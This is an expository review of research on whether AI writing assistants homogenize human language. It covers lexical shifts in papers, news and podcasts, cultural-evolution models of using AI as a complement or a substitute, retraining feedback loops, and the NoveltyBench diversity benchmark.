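A fall in the variance of complexity is little evidence of whose style is disappearing. For their second study, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits were known, including speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, and Facebook posts by 2,691 people. They trained classifiers to predict traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to versions that models had rewritten. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much of their advantage over random guessing the classifiers lost on the rewritten texts.

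| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers' errors on the rewritten texts skewed toward labeling writers as older, male, Democratic and less empathic. As in the experiment where GPT-4o's suggestions moved Indian writers toward American styles, one group's style gained at the expense of another's.

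The loss may be smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers trained the classifiers only on original texts, and a classifier trained on rewritten texts might find cues that these missed. In their third study, they checked links between words and traits, such as the tendency of people who value loyalty to mention friends. They count this link as lost because it was no longer statistically significant after rewriting, but the correlation fell only from 0.075 to 0.060. Other links did not weaken. For example, the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after.

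A writer who doesn't want an employer to guess their age or politics gains privacy when a model removes those clues from their writing, though psychologists who study language then have less data.

### Scientific prose before and after ChatGPT

Scientific writing has been changing for decades, so papers from before and after 2022 would differ even without chatbots. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in five disciplines. Vocabulary variety within papers, measured by the moving-average type-token ratio, showed no significant change in slope in 2022 in any discipline. But the test used one value per year and only three years after 2022, so it could miss a modest change.

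Computer science papers were becoming more alike well before ChatGPT. The share that follow one standard order of seven sections, from abstract to references, grew from 1 to 19 percent over the decade. Their topics also converged as more researchers worked on deep learning, but this convergence has slowed slightly since 2021. The abstracts that Sourati and colleagues studied are also from computer science, so some of the decline in their variance may be part of this longer trend, especially if the trend wasn't linear.

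Much of the sharp rise in topic similarity among biomedical papers after 2022 came from standard passages about licensing, open data and each author's role, which journals had increasingly adopted. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 common phrases of this kind, most of the apparent decline in diversity disappeared.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer baseline. It analyzes 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings, from 1982 to 2026, of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. It compares the papers from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 to 2026, the first that authors could have written with widely available chatbots. Average word length rose from 5.36 to 5.63 letters, and a standard score for reading ease fell from 29.4 to 22.3. Both changes were larger than any between earlier pairs of three-year periods.

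The shift toward longer words began before ChatGPT's release. Kosch and colleagues date the break to 2021 or 2022, and authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020. CHI abolished its page limits in 2021, which may have encouraged denser prose. The researchers conclude that language models accelerated an existing trend.

They also argue that their results contradict homogenization. Vocabulary within papers became more varied (one measure that corrects for length rose by 18.9 percent), and sentence lengths remained as irregular as before. But these measures describe variety within each paper, not differences between papers. Sourati and colleagues also found that average complexity rose in the same texts whose variance fell, so the two sets of results are compatible.

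One of the CHI measures compares papers directly, and its results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models make papers more alike. Kosch and colleagues counted what share of four-word sequences appeared in at least two papers, using equal numbers of papers from every year. The share was between 0.37 and 0.41 percent in the decade before 2021, then between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025. It returned to 0.39 percent in 2026, when more authors than ever were probably using models. Shared phrasing rose before chatbots were available and fell while their use was spreading. Papers could still have become more alike in other ways, such as how they build an argument.

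Text that the authors didn't write can also distort this measure. In an earlier version of the analysis, the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers in one sample. The year before, only 6 percent of papers had contained it. Unless researchers remove such text, a change in a publisher's template can look like a change in how people write.

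### Favorite words in 34 languages

The most visible change is in individual words. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for it in news. To find the words that models overuse, Juzek split up to 100,000 sentences per language in half, all of them from 2020 and 2021. GPT-4.1-mini continued each first half, and Juzek compared a 12-word stretch of its continuation with the same length of the original. Each word's score is the logarithm of

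(model count + ½) / (human count + ½)

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones, a ratio of about 314 after adding 0.5 to each count to prevent division by zero. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

Juzek then compared real news from 2020 and 2021 with news from 2023 and 2024. The 20 most overused words, taken together, became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose 15.1 percent, while the frequency of words that the model and people use equally often fell 4.5 percent. Use of the overused words rose 25.5 percent in English and 70.8 percent in German but fell 33.2 percent in Persian.

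The comparison words help to rule out a general change in the texts, but the mix of news sites in the collection varies from year to year, and Juzek had no source information to correct for this. The average increase also depends on how many words are included, and is 9.9 percent with the 50 most overused words instead of 20. In the ten languages with data going back to 2012, some of the words were already slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT.

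Researchers can account for such a trend by extending it and counting only the use above it. If a word appears 10, 12 and 14 times per million words in three successive years, we would expect 16 in the fourth. If the actual figure is 20, the excess is 4, not the full rise of 6 from the previous year. Trott describes a study of biomedical abstracts that used this method and still found excess use of words such as "delves" and "underscores".

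Even a real excess doesn't mean diversity has fallen. Suppose 90 of 100 writers use "examine" and ten use "explore", for an effective number of about 1.4 words. If 30 of the "examine" group switch to "delve", the effective number rises to about 2.5. It returns to 1.4 if "delve" spreads until 90 writers use it and ten use "examine". A word that models overuse therefore adds variety at first and reduces it only once the word dominates. Juzek notes that the results don't show that languages are already becoming more similar to one another.

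The words that models overuse also differ between companies. Juzek's ranking of overused English words for GPT correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with the ranking for Google's Gemini. If people used several companies' models, they would encounter a wider range of overused words than if everyone used GPT.

Preference training may be one source of these words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites a study of a Llama model that links their overuse to learning from human feedback. Raters' preferences might therefore influence vocabulary in news and scholarship, though none of the evidence connects a particular word to votes on a shared leaderboard.

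### Unscripted speech

People can't paste a model's words into a spontaneous conversation, so a change in unscripted speech is better evidence than a change in writing that they have absorbed its habits. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Of 20 words that researchers associate with language models, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. Combined use of the 20 words rose by about 23 percent, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. But "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common, so speakers didn't adopt all of the models' vocabulary.

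Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended the analysis in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) to 824,634 podcast episodes, the latest from April 2026. They kept only conversations that an audio classifier judged spontaneous. To estimate how often people would have said a word if ChatGPT hadn't appeared, they combined the frequencies of other words that GPT models neither favor nor avoid, weighted to match the word's trend before ChatGPT's release.

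In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more episodes than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by clearly more than chance would explain. The researchers found no such increase when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates. Words that GPT models avoid did not become rarer. Speakers had added words without dropping others, so this is evidence that ChatGPT influenced their speech but not that it made their vocabulary less diverse.

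The researchers also tested whether a chatbot alone could cause such a change. In a picture game, 496 people talked with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for things in the pictures, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the researchers chose the synonym at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. However, the researchers can't tell from a single session whether the effect lasts for weeks.

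Comparing speech with writing helps to distinguish habits people have absorbed from models from direct use of models. In CHI papers, "underscore" rose from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 1.23 in 2026, but in science and technology podcasts it became less common after ChatGPT's release. Its rise in the papers probably comes mostly from authors who write or edit with models. But speech is less formal than scholarly prose, so people who had absorbed the word might still use it mainly in writing.

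"Delve" rose and then fell in both speech and writing. At CHI, its rate rose from 0.07 in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In podcasts, its use peaked around mid-2024 and later dropped below the level the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. People may have started to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have remained more common in podcasts.

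## A cultural evolution model of people who use AI

Most of the writing experiments lasted a single session, and the studies of published texts cover only a few years since ChatGPT's release. To work out what might happen over generations, researchers use models of cultural evolution, the process by which skills, words and customs change as people learn them from one another. These models show what would have to be true for writing to become more alike, but they can't show that it will.

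### How people copy

People who copy successful people look for someone who does a thing well and imitate that person. For example, a young reporter might study a prizewinning colleague's opening paragraphs.

Conformist copying means following the majority more often than its share would predict. Suppose 60 percent of an office's staff end their letters with "Kind regards". A newcomer who imitates one colleague at random has a 60 percent chance of using the phrase, while one who looks at three colleagues' letters and follows the majority has a 65 percent chance. If everyone learns this way, the phrase's share reaches 72 percent a generation later, even if the other phrases are just as good.

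A cultural attractor is a form toward which people tend to change whatever they pass on. Suppose someone reads that time is a rubber band, half remembers the line, and repeats it as "time is a river". If most people misremember unusual metaphors in this direction, the river metaphor spreads even though nobody set out to copy it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) contrasts this biased change with theories in which people select among existing traits. It also describes language models as products of culture that now filter and recombine it.

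An assistant can contribute to each process. People may imitate its prose because it seems skilled or because they see its phrases most often. It can also act as an attractor when it edits a draft, by shifting the text toward the forms it tends to produce.

### Henrich's model of skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents the best-known model of copying successful people and tries to explain why Tasmanians lost much of their technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. Tasmanians had made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

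In the model, N people each have some level of skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to imitate the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, and β measures how widely the results vary. (These symbols are unrelated to the α and β of preference training.) A few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment, and the following generation copies the best of them.

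Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak m lies α below the person copied, and its average is 0.577β above the peak. The probability that one result falls below x is exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β)). The probability that all N results do is this number raised to the power N, which equals the same formula with m + β ln N in place of m. The best of N learners therefore follows the same curve, moved up by β ln N, and the best skill changes in each generation by an average of

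−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Errors lower skill by α, while the luck of the best learner raises it. Luck helps more when results vary widely and when more people are learning. With an α of 5 and a β of 1, skill grows only if there are more than about 83 learners. For a harder skill with an α of 9, there must be more than about 4,550. A smaller population can therefore lose its most complex techniques while its simple ones keep improving. Tasmanian stone tools did improve slightly during the isolation.

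Other archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in a cold maritime climate. Henrich answers that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. This makes climate a poor explanation, though it doesn't prove that population size was the cause.

### AI as a complement and as a substitute

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues added AI to Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026). They assume that AI brings people closer to the best person's skill, which lowers α, and makes their results more uniform, which lowers β. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a substitute give it a brief instruction and let it produce most of the result.

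In the researchers' main comparison, the complement lowers α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while the substitute lowers both by 50 percent. They chose these figures as illustrations rather than measuring them. The table applies these reductions to 1,000 people with an α of 5 and a β of 1. The last two columns compare learners with the person they copied.

| Use of AI | α | β | Best learner | Average learner |
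|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | +2.5 | −4.4 |
| Complement | 4 | 0.95 | +3.1 | −3.5 |
| Substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | +1.2 | −2.2 |

The average learner does best with the substitute, but the most skilled learner does worst with it, and the next generation learns from the most skilled. After ten generations, the highest skill has risen by about 25 points without AI, 31 with the complement and 12 with the substitute. By the third generation, the average skill among substitute users is also below that of a population without AI.

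About 7 in 1,000 people surpass the person they copied, whether they use the substitute or no AI. The substitute doesn't change this rate because it halves both α and β, and the rate depends only on their ratio. But people who use the substitute surpass the person they copied by only half as much. With the complement, about 15 in 1,000 people surpass the person they copied.

In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the substitute led at first, but the complement overtook it after 18 generations. The change probably took longer than in the table because only 10 percent of each simulated population used AI at the start.

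### Why substitution spreads

People in the model also copy one another's way of using AI. A person with skill z₁ meets someone with skill z₂ at random and adopts their habit with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(z₂ − z₁)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with skill in place of a rating, and δ sets how strongly people respond to a difference in skill. The researchers list a δ of 10. At that value, a person has an 88 percent chance of adopting the habit of someone 0.2 points more skilled.

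In a mixed population, everyone learns from the same best person, regardless of how that person uses AI. Someone who uses the substitute gets a better average result and still benefits from discoveries by people whose work varies more. In the example, substitute users average 1.2 points more than complement users and 2.2 points more than people without AI. These gaps stay the same as substitution spreads, so it keeps spreading even though progress slows for everyone.

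Zhong and colleagues confirmed this with the replicator equation, in which a habit's share of the population, x, grows at a rate of x times the difference between its users' average skill and everyone's average skill. Complement users displaced people without AI, but substitute users displaced both groups. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of short metaphors, likewise suggests that incentives may spread homogenization even where people know it harms them collectively.

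### When separate groups reverse the result

The outcome can change if people learn mostly within separate groups. A group of substitute users can then copy only its own members, so it suffers the full effect of its lost variation. A group of complement users becomes more skilled than other groups, and outsiders who meet its members adopt their habit. This is group selection, in which a habit spreads because it helps the group, even though each member would do better in the short run without it.

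Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, which started with no AI users, 10 percent complement users, and 10 percent substitute users. In a run where people compared habits within their own group 85 percent of the time, complement use became dominant in all three groups. When people could meet anyone, substitute use became dominant instead. Across a larger set of runs with other settings, complement use prevailed only when more than about 90 percent of encounters were within the group. When that share was lower, complement use sometimes spread for a while before substitute use replaced it.

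Even where the complement wins, progress may be slower than without AI. In those later runs, the complement lowered α, which sets the loss from error, by 20 percent and β, which sets the gain from luck, by 50 percent. Whenever skill was growing without AI, the gain was larger than the loss, so reducing the gain by a greater proportion must slow the growth. Under these settings, group selection favors the less harmful kind of AI use over the more harmful one.

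Boundaries themselves also slow improvement, because people have fewer others to learn from. In the earlier example, a group of 333 people without AI gains 1.4 points per generation, compared with 2.5 for all 1,000 together. Still, 333 complement users gain 2.1 points, more than the 1.2 that 1,000 substitute users gain together. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organizations and training specialized models on different data. A newspaper whose reporters learn mainly from one another might resemble one of these groups. People who write online can copy almost anyone, so the conditions for group selection seem much less likely to hold there.

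### Traditions already in decline

Substitution does less harm where a skill was already being lost. The table shows how much the best skill among 1,000 people changes per generation as the skill becomes harder to pass on, with β fixed at 1.

| α | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.5 | +6.3 | +3.2 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 12 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −2.3 |

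Because the substitute halves both α and β, it halves the rate of change, whether the skill is growing or declining. For the hardest skill in the table, the substitute is slightly better than the complement, because reducing error matters more there than preserving variation. For the easiest skill, both kinds of AI use slow progress.

A tradition can also decline because few people learn it. Suppose only 50 poets still study an old verse form, with an α of 5 and a β of 1. Without AI, their best skill falls by 0.5 points per generation. Substitution reduces the loss to about 0.3, while complement use turns it into a gain of about 0.3. An assistant that helps people reproduce the form could preserve it, even though the same kind of use would slow a thriving tradition.

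Substitution reduces growth most in large populations, where the best of many learners would otherwise be far ahead. With a million learners and an α of 5, it lowers growth from 9.4 to 4.7 points per generation. One sentence in the supplement by Zhong and colleagues suggests that losing variation harms large populations less, but their inequality and simulations indicate the opposite.

### Skill is not style

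β measures how much people differ in skill. Two essays can be equally good and have nothing in common, while ten imitations of one novelist can range from dreadful to superb. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless support a lower β partly with studies of how similar AI-assisted texts are. A narrower range of quality would be more direct evidence, and Doshi and Hauser's experiment points to one, since GPT-4's ideas helped the least creative writers most.

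Henrich's learners also all recognize the most skilled person and copy no one else. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* points out that prestige, similarity and conformity don't affect whom they copy. This is a reasonable simplification for fishing spears, since people can see who catches the most fish. But readers disagree about who writes best, and many writers learn from a friend or a famous author. If every writer copied the same person, as in the model, their styles would probably converge even without AI.

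The model has limits even as an account of skill. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often cite it but rarely test it directly. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* extends the model by including the effort of learning, which limits how much knowledge can accumulate. An assistant that made learning easier might raise that limit, a benefit that changing α and β alone doesn't capture.

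The AI in the model also only helps people imitate the best human, so it never discovers anything itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives AlphaGo's unconventional move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol as an example of novelty from a machine. Zhong and colleagues accept that new AI systems might overcome the loss of human variation before progress stalls. If so, writing could keep improving while its style became more uniform.

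### An illustration with style

To illustrate how style might change, using invented numbers, suppose we place every writer on one scale from plain to ornate. Each period, writers move 20 percent of the way toward an assistant's style, and their own experiences add new variation with a variance of 1.

If all writers use assistants with the same style, each keeps 80 percent of their distance from it. Variance depends on squared distance, so 0.8² = 0.64 of the old variance remains. In the long run, the variance V satisfies

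V = 0.64V + 1

which gives V = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8.

Suppose the assistants' own styles have a variance of 10. If writers choose an assistant at random in every period, the choice adds 0.2² × 10 = 0.4 to the variance each time, and the long-run variance is 1.4/0.36 ≈ 3.9. If each writer keeps to one assistant, writers with different assistants settle around different points, and the long-run variance is 2.8 + 10 = 12.8.

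| Variance among assistants | Writers switch at random | Each writer keeps to one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Switching between assistants makes one person's writing more varied over time but leaves the population less varied, because everyone is pulled toward the same average. Convergence among assistants therefore reduces variety most among loyal users, who stay with one assistant. When the variance among assistants falls from 10 to 5, the variance among loyal users falls by 5, and the variance among switchers falls by only about 0.6. If shared leaderboards made models more alike, the loss of variety in people's writing would depend on how many users are loyal.

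*Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes Axelrod's model of culture, which has a similar pattern. Agents on a grid exchange traits with neighbors who resemble them, so neighbors become alike, but distinct regions can survive. Writers who share an assistant would form such a region, as long as the assistants stay different from one another. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that more diverse AI agents and more fine-grained interaction between people and AI both help preserve collective diversity.

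The long-run variance in the illustration depends heavily on how strongly writers are pulled toward a shared style. If they move 10 percent toward it instead of 20, the variance is 5.3 instead of 2.8. The effect isn't specific to AI, since writers who moved 20 percent toward their own group's average would also end up at 2.8. An assistant reduces variety only if it replaces more varied influences or pulls people more strongly than those influences did. Companies' models differ more clearly in style than in ideas, so staying with one company's model would probably protect variety of style better than variety of ideas.

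### When assistants learn from their users

The assistants in the illustration never change, but in practice companies retrain them, partly on text by people who have used earlier versions. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how this affects style. Each writer in the model has a fixed preferred style and settles at a mixture of that style and the assistant's. The assistant's share of the mixture, λ, is the writer's conformity.

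Suppose one writer chooses "but" over "however" 80 percent of the time, another does so 20 percent of the time, and the assistant does so 10 percent of the time. If λ is 0.5, the writers settle at 45 and 15 percent, which halves the gap between them from 60 to 30 percentage points.

Now suppose the company keeps retraining the assistant on what both people write. The assistant eventually uses "but" 50 percent of the time, and the writers settle at 65 and 35 percent, still 30 points apart. When everyone conforms equally, retraining moves the shared norm but doesn't bring writers closer together. It can bring them closer when some conform more than others.

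Personalized assistants preserve more variety. If half of each retraining update comes from the user's own writing and half from the population's average, the writers settle at 70 and 30 percent, a gap of 40 points. If the whole update comes from the user's writing, the gap returns to 60. In simulations with 100 writers, final diversity was about three times as high with full personalization as with none. The simulations use invented styles, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in real writing.

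These writers never lose their preferred styles, which always pull them partly back. Retraining could do more harm where nothing pulls people back. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a group of people estimating an unknown number. Each makes their own measurements and consults an assistant that pools everyone's beliefs. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

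Each trip around this loop multiplies confidence by the number of people, times the assistant's trust in each person, times each person's trust in the assistant. With 100 people and a trust of 0.2 in both directions, the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Confidence then grows so fast that new measurements soon hardly matter, and the group settles on a false value. With a trust of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, which is below the threshold of 1, so the feedback fades and the group finds the truth. But people may trust an assistant less when they know it is repeating a crowd's opinions, and checking facts elsewhere would also weaken the loop.

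The researchers looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages to ChatGPT. The trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches to new GPT versions that they could test. Over the whole period, however, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures showed lower diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

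The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people use the site for without changing what they believe. The study also concerns topics and concepts, so a drop in its measures wouldn't show that people had begun to write in the same style.

Han and colleagues describe another loop, in which people select among language models through training feedback or by favoring one product over another. Arena votes are one form of this selection. If people come to like the style they read every day, their votes will favor models that resemble earlier ones, and leaderboards could preserve a style they helped spread. The models of Zhong and colleagues and of Thejaswi and colleagues leave out this loop, and its strength is unknown.

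### Writers who want to stand out

In the model so far, writers only move toward an assistant's style, but real writers also have reasons to move away from it. A university may reject an applicant whose essay reads like many others. Thejaswi and colleagues include this motive in a second model, where writers choose how far to conform. Writers in this model benefit from being easy to read and from being different from others, but lose by abandoning their own style.

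Suppose these motives have weights of 3, 1 and 1. Each writer then chooses a λ of (3 − 1)/((3 − 1) + 1) ≈ 0.67. The best λ for the group is only 0.5, because a writer who moves toward the norm also makes everyone else less distinctive, a harm that the writer doesn't suffer. Diversity, measured by squared distance, would be 2.25 times as high if everyone chose 0.5. The desire to stand out therefore limits conformity, but by less than would be best for the group. The exact figures assume that writers' quirks are unrelated to one another, which is unlikely among people who went to the same schools.

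In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether people act on this motive. They had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a pitch for a digital camera. They let half of each group use GPT-5 mini as they liked, and randomly offered people a bonus for either originality or technical quality.

Among people who used AI to write pitches, those rewarded for originality produced more varied texts on six of seven embedding measures. The effect on stories was mostly in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In the median pitch, 67 percent of short word sequences came from the AI when originality was rewarded, compared with 87 percent when quality was. Those rewarded for originality still consulted the assistant but used less of its text, which resembles a move from using AI as a substitute toward using it as a complement.

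The originality bonus did not restore all the variety. AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. Only the top-ranked writers received the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the difference. People with more AI experience used more of the AI's text, which suggests that familiarity alone won't teach writers to be distinctive.

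Outside experiments, it is hard to tell when writers are avoiding an AI style. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) proposes that people adapt in several distinct ways once they know about AI detection. In papers from the CHI conference, 11 of 17 words associated with AI had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those 11 had dropped below their original level by 2026. Kosch and colleagues doubt that authors were avoiding these seven words, because other well-known AI words stayed common. They think newer models stopped producing them. If so, the style of authors who used AI assistants changed along with the assistants' style.

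### Remixed images

A natural way to test these ideas is to follow people who build on one another's AI-assisted work over many steps. No study has done this for writing, but *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studies a close counterpart in images. The website Artbreeder holds daily "remix parties", where it posts one picture and users create new ones with AI from any picture already entered. The paper analyzes 130,882 images from 368 parties over 13 months.

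They report that images became simpler and less novel during a party and converged on common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. These themes look like cultural attractors, but the measured trend is very small. An image made one standard deviation later in the party was 0.01 standard deviations less novel, whereas an image was 0.46 standard deviations more novel when the images it came from were one standard deviation more novel. Images more remixes away from the original weren't reliably less novel and were slightly more complex. The researchers identified the common themes by looking through the images. They had no parties without AI for comparison, so the drift could come from the image models, the users or the site's customs.

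Images one standard deviation more novel received about 4 percent more likes but about 1 percent fewer remixes. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that artists prefer to remix material that is easy to modify, as musicians often sample simple drum breaks. The model explains little of the variation in remixes, so the 1 percent figure is weak evidence. But if the pattern is real, people can like novel images more and still base new work on more familiar ones.

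## Leaderboards that reward variety

An arena voter sees one answer from each model, so they can't tell whether a model gives everyone else the same answer. Most research benchmarks have the same weakness. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that more than 90 percent judged models on a single answer per question. Their own benchmark, *NoveltyBench*, judges models on ten answers per question.

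### Scoring ten answers together

NoveltyBench consists of 1,100 requests that have many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and GPT-4o helped them select the other 1,000 from WildChat conversations. Each model answers every request ten times in separate conversations, and a classifier sorts the ten answers into groups. Two answers belong in different groups only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names go in the same group.

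To turn the groups into a score, the researchers imagine a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p. They set p, the user's patience, to 0.8. The first answer in a group earns credit for its quality, and later answers in that group earn nothing. For k answers, the score is

(1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × nᵢ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of the i-th answer, and nᵢ is 1 if that answer is new and 0 if it is a repeat. The fraction in front keeps the score on the same scale as quality, so ten different answers of quality 0.8 score exactly 0.8.

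Suppose one model gives the same answer of quality 0.9 ten times, and another gives five different answers of quality 0.8 and then repeats them. The first model has the higher average quality, 0.9 to 0.8. With a patience of 0.8 and ten answers, the fraction in front is about 0.224. The first model earns credit only for its first answer, so it scores 0.224 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20. The second earns credit for its first five and scores 0.224 × 0.8 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41) ≈ 0.60.

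When patience is zero, the formula gives the quality of the first answer, and the first model wins again. The second model overtakes it when users ask for another answer more than about one time in nine, so even a low patience can reverse the ranking.

Real models don't present their ideas in such a convenient order. A model that picks at random from five equally likely ideas will usually repeat some before using them all, which lowers its average score to about 0.49. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* objects that NoveltyBench penalizes answers that come later. If the second model repeated its first idea five times before offering the other four, it would score 0.32. The penalty makes sense for an impatient reader but not for someone who plans to read all ten answers.

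### Small models at the top

The researchers tested 20 models and rated quality from 1 to 10. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

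Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than the 2.24 that one perfect answer repeated ten times would earn. Google's Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models tested, came first. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the results show that a leaderboard that rewards variety would rank models very differently from one that judges single answers, where larger models usually win.

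Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 requests they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. They all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more. Three of the models roughly matched the researchers' variety when shown their own earlier answers and told to give a different one, but the main score measures variety without such help.

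### What counts as different, and as good

NoveltyBench depends on a classifier to recognize repeats. The researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labeled themselves. They report its accuracy on 100 more pairs as 79 percent in the main text and 71 percent in the appendix. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the classifier's output had a correlation of only 0.60 with people's judgments, lower than ordinary embeddings had. For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country, the correlation was 0.13.

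Jain and colleagues propose measuring variety only where a task calls for it, using an LLM judge that applies a different standard to each type of task. Models earn no credit for variety on questions with one correct answer, so they can't gain by inventing alternatives. However, someone has to define the types and sort every request into one. In their test, the researchers told the judges the correct type, but a public leaderboard would need a way to identify it.

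Even a request with many good answers may not call for variety. NoveltyBench includes the question "What's the best car to get in 2023?" GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota five times in the published examples, while the eight researchers named eight different cars. But each researcher would probably name the same car if asked again, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want a model to be equally consistent.

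The quality ratings come from a reward model, which may be a poor judge of creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in which trained raters had already chosen the better one. The texts in each pair were similar in length and had no obvious errors. Four standard reward models, including one from the family that NoveltyBench uses, matched the raters' choices 52.7 percent of the time on average, barely better than chance. A reward model that reasons in writing before choosing reached 81.8 percent on the English pairs, so better judges are possible. The standard models can probably still tell a decent poem from gibberish, but a leaderboard shouldn't rely on them to rank decent poems.

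### Why competing writers differ

NoveltyBench rewards a model for not repeating itself. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) argues that competition also rewards variety among people. It analyzes a setting in which writers use AI to produce work for the same audience, and those who offer the same idea have to share its value.

Suppose two writers can each choose between an idea worth 3 and one worth 2. If both choose the better idea, they split its value and get 1.5 each, so either would gain by switching to the other idea for 2. Raghavan finds that each writer settles on choosing the better idea 80 percent of the time. Either idea then yields 1.8 on average, since 3 × (1 − 0.8/2) = 1.8 and 2 × (1 − 0.2/2) = 1.8.

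The audience would do best if each writer chose the better idea only 60 percent of the time. If each idea counts once, however many writers offer it, the audience then receives an average value of 3.8, compared with 3.6 when writers follow their own interests and 3 when both always choose the better idea. Writers diversify too little because someone who duplicates an idea takes part of its value from the other writer. Raghavan proves that writers generally diversify too little, that more competitors lead to more variety, and that the total value is always at least half of the best possible.

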